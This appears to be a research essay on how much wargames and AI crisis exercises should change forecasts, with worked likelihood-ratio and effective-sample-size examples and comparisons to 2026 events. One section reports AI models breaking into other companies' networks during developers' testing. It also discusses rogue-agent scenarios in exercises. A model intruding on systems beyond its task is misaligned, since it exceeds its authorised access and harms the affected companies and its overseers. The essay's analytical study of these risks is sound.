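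In a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Their restraint is strong evidence about the players because the rules favoured nuclear use. Sigma II-64 is weaker evidence because the umpires ruled out American nuclear weapons during the game, which made part of the choice for the players.

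Results also depended on who played. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes an even sharper contrast inside RAND in the early 1950s, where mathematicians and social scientists designed separate Cold War games. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A historian who found only one group's files could conclude that RAND had predicted events well or badly, depending on which group it was.

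Students were good enough players for Green's disputes, so how much they differ from officials presumably depends on the subject. Most students have some idea of how a pay negotiation feels, but few have dealt professionally with the consequences of a nuclear strike. AI crises are probably closer to the nuclear case, at least for decisions about war. Language models may differ from officials even more than students do, since the models in Payne's games used tactical nuclear weapons almost every time.

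### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

There has been much less time to compare AI exercises with real events. The exercises have also produced so many different stories that almost any event of 2026 will resemble one of them. Nobody listed forecasts beforehand, so the comparisons below have the same weakness as those for Sigma. A feature of real events that no published exercise included is therefore more informative than another loose match.

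In the spring, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays the details from CNN's four sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

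*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US officials called off an operation to board a Chinese ship after they examined the AI-linked intelligence report more closely and found the mistake. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. One anonymous source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how Beijing would have responded, and it might only have protested angrily.

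The episode resembles RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where players suspected China early and felt pressure to act before they knew who was responsible. Those players wanted a better way to trace an attack, much as the officials in the ship case needed a quick way to trace a claim to its source. The episode differs from the Intelligence Rising games, in which no team about to deploy its AI ever held back. The real officials stopped at the last minute after learning that the reason for acting was false, whereas a team that held back in the games would have had to give up a likely victory.

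No published exercise had given players a briefing that contained an AI's mistake. In these exercises, AI is a technology that states compete for, a weapon, a system that has escaped human control, or an adviser whose contribution everyone can identify. Players in a RAND session may doubt what the expert's briefing implies, but they have little reason to suspect that a chatbot has misread a cargo list.

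The official format probably made the error harder to catch. Suppose that one AI-assisted report in 200 contains a mistake this serious, and that two reviewers in turn each catch 90 per cent of the mistakes they see. One report in 20,000 would still contain such a mistake after review. If one reviewer skipped the check because the format looked familiar, it would be one in 2,000. Organisers could easily test for this effect by giving half of their groups a briefing with a hidden AI error and recording who asks where the information came from.

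### AI on the agenda in Beijing

AI was on the agenda for President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Beijing in May. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote about the preparations that week in *Ahead of Beijing*. The three Americans had visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April as private experts to discuss the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. After talking with researchers, officials and industry representatives, they concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries. They had gone there to argue for such a dialogue, which is a reason to trust their optimism slightly less.

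RAND's players had wanted Washington and Beijing to open a private channel about rogue AI before any crisis, and these conversations are a modest step in that direction. The timing fits Intelligence Rising less well, because talks between the blocs in that game usually started late, whereas the two presidents planned to discuss AI before either side had won the race. How early that was depends on when the race ends. The meeting does not contradict the finding that treaties with inspections are rare, since AI was only an item on its agenda.

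Unofficial visitors played a part that published exercises did not include. Neither the standard version of Intelligence Rising nor RAND's China scenarios have a role for a former official who can test an idea informally without committing anybody. Adding one might make early agreement easier, because a government could learn whether an offer was acceptable before risking a public refusal.

Exercises may also have influenced these events. Steven Kelly works for the Institute for Security and Technology, which held the Washington simulation about a lost AI system, and Karson Elmgren used to work at RAND. If people who organise or study exercises go on to arrange the talks that players recommended, that supports the preparation view. The match between exercises and events is then poor evidence that exercises can forecast what states will do, because people involved in the exercises helped to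 produce it.

### Export controls on an American company

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

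The US government used an existing legal tool to take products away from a leading developer. By contrast, American teams in Intelligence Rising tended to coax companies into cooperating, and players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise mostly discussed how to help American developers. Facilitators who make it difficult for an American team to nationalise a company may be right about Congress and the courts, but an administration can evidently restrain a company without nationalising it.

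Export controls appear in the games as a measure against China, as in the Paris session. None of the published accounts describes a US team using them to withdraw an American company's models, or reversing such a decision within three weeks. The whole episode would not show up in a game with two-year turns, because it would begin and end between moves.

Anthropic did not act voluntarily, and nobody was about to deploy radically transformative AI, so the withdrawal is not an example of the restraint that players never showed at the end of a race. It does suggest that exercise designers should give the US government a quick, temporary way to stop a company and see whether players use it before the final turn.

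### Models that broke into other companies

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine internal testing. Anthropic had reported four such incidents by early September. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes the disclosures and the alarm that followed.

Exercise designers had anticipated the basic event. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, rogue agents spread through the world's networks, and the game behind Epstein's adjudication experiment involved AI agents inside a company's servers. The real incidents were easier to handle in one respect, because the developers revealed which models were responsible, whereas RAND's players had spent much of their time trying to work out who was attacking.

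The incidents also challenge how some games represent a dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project gives its AI player a set of values, and RAND's players wondered what the rogue agents wanted. The Intercept's technology reporter Sam Biddle compares the real models to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it, and objects to inferring bad intentions from unexpected behaviour. A model that breaks into a server to complete an assigned task need not have any wider goal. Whether it might acquire one is disputed, but an exercise could include this more ordinary failure without settling that question.

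No published exercise had predicted that the break-ins would begin during testing. The models reached other companies' systems while their own developers were testing them. Intelligence Rising puts the main danger at deployment, when a team makes its safety roll. A rule closer to the events of 2026 would add a smaller roll every time a team tests a powerful model, and would let the team decide whether to tell anyone about a failure. In the real cases the companies did tell people, though the games' secretive company players might not have.

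The political reaction fits RAND's results fairly well. Some American politicians called for an emergency "kill switch" or a halt to AI development, while Trump and some of his key allies opposed drastic limits. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some players had likewise insisted that AI development continue during the attack. Biddle complains that the alarm about rogue models drew attention away from the ship incident, in which a person had supervised the AI throughout. Exercises could reproduce that problem by giving players both crises in the same week and only enough time to deal with one.

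## How far an exercise result should change a forecast

Comparing old games with later events gives a forecaster little help in interpreting the next result. If an AI race game ends without a treaty, how much that should change a forecast of relations between Washington and Beijing, if at all, depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

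### A game that ends without an agreement

A forecaster might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a US–China agreement on AI is reachable, meaning that both governments would sign one if somebody found the right terms. A game then ends without an agreement. Because players can run out of time or bargain badly, this might happen in 80 per cent of games even if an agreement is reachable, and in 95 per cent if it is not. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84.

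The forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio, 0.84. A probability of 20 per cent equals odds of 0.25 (one to four), and 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21. Converting the odds back into a probability gives 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17 per cent.

The forecast barely moves because the game was likely to end in failure whether or not an agreement is reachable. An agreement would have been much more informative. On the same assumptions, 20 per cent of games end in agreement if one is reachable and 5 per cent do if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the forecast would rise to 50 per cent. It would take about eight failures to offset one agreement.

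The 80 and 95 per cent are guesses, and the right figures depend on the quality of the exercise. If the rules make a treaty almost impossible, players will fail about 95 per cent of the time whether or not an agreement is reachable in reality, and the forecast should stay at 20 per cent. If the game were so realistic that players failed only 30 per cent of the time when an agreement was reachable, one failure would cut the forecast to 7 per cent. Green's experiments with pay and business disputes are the closest we have to evidence on how realistic such games are, but none of those disputes was between nuclear powers.

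People also change their forecasts for reasons unrelated to likelihood ratios. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a pilot experiment with 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them first read a scenario in which they were the US president and had to decide whether to attack China, which was about to hand control of its military to a self-improving AI. About 38 per cent of these readers authorised the strike. Yet the group that read the scenario gave higher chances than the other group to all four kinds of US–China cooperation in the survey. For a mutual pause in AI development, the figures were 19 per cent and 13 per cent respectively.

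The sample is very small, and the combined result is barely statistically significant. But the fictional paragraph contained no evidence about whether governments cooperate, yet it seems to have moved the estimate for a pause by six points, about twice as far as the whole game moved the forecast above. A four-hour exercise may likewise change players' view of the future without giving them evidence about it.

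### Forty-three games that count as nine

A forecaster with many independent games could apply the ratio once for each. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had ended without an agreement, doing so would lower the forecast from 20 per cent to about one in 6,500. Games run with one set of rules and three facilitators don't justify that much confidence.

Games run by the same person tend to resemble one another, since that person explains the rules in the same way, makes similar rulings and drops similar hints. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it by working out how many independent observations the sample is worth:

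n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the number of games, *m* is the number run by each facilitator, and *ρ* is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. *ρ* is 0 if these games are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all give the same result. With 43 games, about 14 per facilitator and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 43 / (1 + 13 × 0.3), or about nine. Nine failures would lower the forecast to 5 per cent, a large but believable change.

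Nobody has published the correlation between games run by the same facilitator. The 43 games would be worth 19 independent ones if it were 0.1, and six if it were 0.5. Running more games with the same three facilitators would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 they could never be worth more than ten independent games. At that same correlation, 43 games split among ten facilitators would be worth about 22.

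Even nine may be too high. The formula treats the three facilitators as independent, although they exchanged lessons for years. It also doesn't correct for errors that all the games share, such as a scoring system that rewards racing.

The same correction applies to players who discuss a crisis together. The 50 people in RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency would provide about as much evidence as 11 independent advisers if the correlation within each group were 0.3.

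A few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement, but a forecaster needs the exact number to know whether to raise or lower the forecast. "A few" could mean three or six. If we scale the evidence down to nine games' worth, three agreements in 43 games would lower the forecast from 20 to about 13 per cent, whereas six would raise it to about 27 per cent.

### What different claims need

Organisers could avoid much of this difficulty by claiming only that something can happen, which takes far less evidence to show than how often it will happen.

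A single run may be enough to show that an outcome is possible, provided the players chose it freely. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) give an example in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, from the International Crisis Wargame, the Hoover series with 580 players. One team, worried that the enemy could hack its nuclear command network, gave lower-level commanders authority to launch a nuclear retaliation even if the enemy had attacked only the network, and planned to tell the enemy so. That plan is enough to put the idea on a list of things a frightened government might try. The human extinction that ended the Paris session of Intelligence Rising does not meet this condition, because no player chose it.

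Showing that a mechanism can operate requires a record of why players acted as they did, preferably one that could also have counted against the theory. Schneider and her co-authors wanted to know whether hacking threats cause escalation through fear or through overconfidence, so they collected a written plan from every team and a survey from every player. The results gave little support to the fear explanation. No plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to worry about a vulnerable network. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of players whose side was vulnerable and could not hack back thought the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

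The results gave more support to the overconfidence explanation. In the more intense second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on hacking. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no means of hacking the enemy's network planned to hack it anyway. This is fairly strong evidence that a cyber weapon can tempt people into a wider attack, though it doesn't establish how often real governments would give in.

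To claim that one condition matters more than another, organisers need to compare groups that differ only in that condition. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four versions of the game, which varied whether a team could hack the enemy's network and whether the enemy could hack theirs. In the second scenario, nuclear weapons featured in the plans of 21 per cent of the teams that could hack but not be hacked, 11 per cent of those that could hack and be hacked, and none of those that could not hack. If half the teams could hack and nine teams included nuclear weapons in their plans, the probability that all nine could hack by chance would be about 1 in 500.

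The finding about nuclear alerts in the first scenario is weaker. Around 40 per cent of teams that could hack the enemy put their forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of the others. With only 115 teams, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The actual probability of an event is the hardest thing to estimate from a game. Nuclear weapons featured in 9 per cent of the second-scenario games that Schneider and colleagues ran. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 plays of SIGNAL, an online board game in which three players compete for land and resources and two of them have nuclear weapons. Its regression implies that a player used one in about 73 per cent of games. In Payne's games between language models, the figure was 95 per cent. These figures differ too much to all be the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis, and probably none of them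 is.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that followed experiments like Payne's. A headline that repeats the 95 per cent without the game's scoring rules can lead readers to treat it as a forecast. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities from their own simulations, but defend the comparisons between hawkish and dovish leaders.

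An exercise could yield a real-world probability only if its scenarios occurred about as often in the game as in life, its players chose as leaders do, and earlier forecasts made this way had proved roughly accurate. No exercise meets all these conditions. A forecaster can still start with an estimate based on other evidence and use the game to adjust it. In a pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agreed about the chances of nuclear use and later escalation. Such estimates would be a sensible starting point, and the amount of disagreement gives some idea of their uncertainty.

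### Designs that would earn more weight

Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues point out in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs, built for exploration and without rigorous data collection. SIGNAL was an attempt to address these weaknesses. Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 of its games. The nuclear powers had only large weapons in 209 of them, and in the other 216 they also had "tailored" ones, with a small blast or an electromagnetic pulse. The extra weapons raised the share of games with nuclear use by less than one percentage point.

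This result does not prove that tailored weapons are harmless. Even with 425 games, the margin of error is about eight points. When Reddie and Goldblum put similar choices to people in a survey, the weapons did significantly increase nuclear use. They wanted to check both methods against real cases, but there are almost none. Players also knew that SIGNAL would end after five rounds. Leaving out the last round, when nobody could retaliate, increased the estimated effect to about five points, still within the margin of error. Organisers of AI race games could run the same check, since their players also know roughly when the game will end.

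AI exercises have also used random assignment, on a much smaller scale. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held in early 2023 with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. All of them faced the same escalating rival, but some learned how far it had built AI into its military and government, while others knew only that it had done so to some extent. The two groups behaved alike in most respects, but in the last round those who did not know the extent of the rival's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks.

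CSIS concludes from the similarities that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but a sample this small would miss all but very large effects. If the players sat in four rooms and responses within each room had a correlation of 0.3, they provided about as much information as ten independent people. The significant difference could also be due to chance, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will look significant even if there are no real differences.

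Registering predictions in advance deals with this problem. Before the first run, RAND could publish a statement predicting that groups who learn early that rogue agents carried out an attack will recommend military action against China at least 20 percentage points less often than groups who do not. The statement would also have to say how many runs RAND planned and how it would classify an ambiguous recommendation. Schneider and colleagues did most of what registration requires by setting out what teams should do under each of their three hypotheses. Registration also gives such predictions a date that readers can check.

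Games run by independent facilitators would be more useful evidence than extra games run by the same people. The International Crisis Wargame took place in eleven locations, one of them virtual. Its teams had no live opponent or adjudicator, which gave facilitators few chances to influence them but also meant the game could not test bargaining. SIGNAL had live opponents and used fixed rules instead of an adjudicator. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* offers the materials for its crisis game to anyone who wants to host it. If people who doubt that AGI is near ran Intelligence Rising with their own facilitators and still saw the same races, that would be stronger evidence than another dozen games run by its designers.

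Full data release protects against the risk that organisers will publish only their most dramatic games. Suppose that a game ends in war 30 per cent of the time if AI crises are very dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if they are not. A war in one randomly chosen game then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if an organiser plays ten games and describes a war whenever there is at least one, readers will hear about a war 97 per cent of the time if AI crises are very dangerous and 65 per cent of the time if they are not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, even though readers see the same account of a war. Schneider and colleagues have put their replication files in a public archive, so other researchers can count all the games.

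The most convincing test would be to measure whether exercises improve forecasts of later events. Organisers could turn their findings into dated questions, such as whether Washington and Beijing will announce a private channel for AI emergencies by the end of 2027. They would then randomly assign forecasters to two groups, show the after-action report to only one, and ask both for probabilities. A standard score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Moving from 20 to 17 per cent improves the score from 0.040 to 0.029 if the event does not happen, and worsens it from 0.64 to 0.69 if it does. One question would be too few to show whether reading about exercises improves forecasts, but 50 might be enough.

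### Cost and secrecy

The obvious objection is that experiments need many runs, and Tecott calls wargames extremely resource intensive. Tecott advises scholars not to use them where real data are readily available. Suppose half of all groups recommend mobilising against China under one briefing and 20 per cent do so under another. RAND would need about 72 runs of the same scenario to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, compared with the four in its Robot Insurgency report. If 35 per cent recommended mobilising under the second briefing, it would need about 330.

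Much of this money is already being spent, however. RAND has held hundreds of simulations across its scenarios. If it concentrated on one scenario for a while, giving half the groups a different briefing would add little to the cost. Smith and colleagues edited the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, whereas RAND would have to make its changes in the first few sessions and then keep the text fixed. Smaller groups would also help. The 580 players in the Hoover series formed 115 teams, but groups of 13 would have produced only about 45. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to pay for experimental games on a larger scale.

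Automated games cost even less to run. CIA's *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes software that uses language models to run open-ended games, including ones about responding to AI incidents. It can respond to any move and introduce unexpected events. But Lamparth and colleagues found systematic differences between models and human experts. Repeated runs with one model also add little evidence if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand runs would be worth about three independent ones. The software may be most useful for finding confusing instructions and lopsided choices before an organiser takes up officials' time.

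The extra expense would be wasted on some exercises. An agency can find out in one afternoon, without a control group, whether it has a plan for disconnecting infected systems, for example.

Secrecy is a harder objection, because officials speak more freely when nobody will publish their remarks, and a list of the systems they consider undefended would help an attacker. But a forecaster seldom needs the remarks or the list. The scenario version, the group's recommendation and the number of players who disagreed would usually be enough. Lamparth and colleagues released their data, code and materials, except information that would have violated the human players' privacy. According to PolicyEd, Hoover wants to create an open archive of wargames. Designers can also use invented countries, as SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame do, though players may then leave out what they know about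 real ones.

None of this would let outsiders assess an exercise whose scenario is classified. A government could still give its predictions to an internal auditor who had no part in the game, and later publish how many came true. Without a record like that, outsiders cannot estimate the likelihood ratio. The Situation Room exercise of 2022 may have taught the officials who took part a great deal, but it gives everyone else no reason to change their forecasts.
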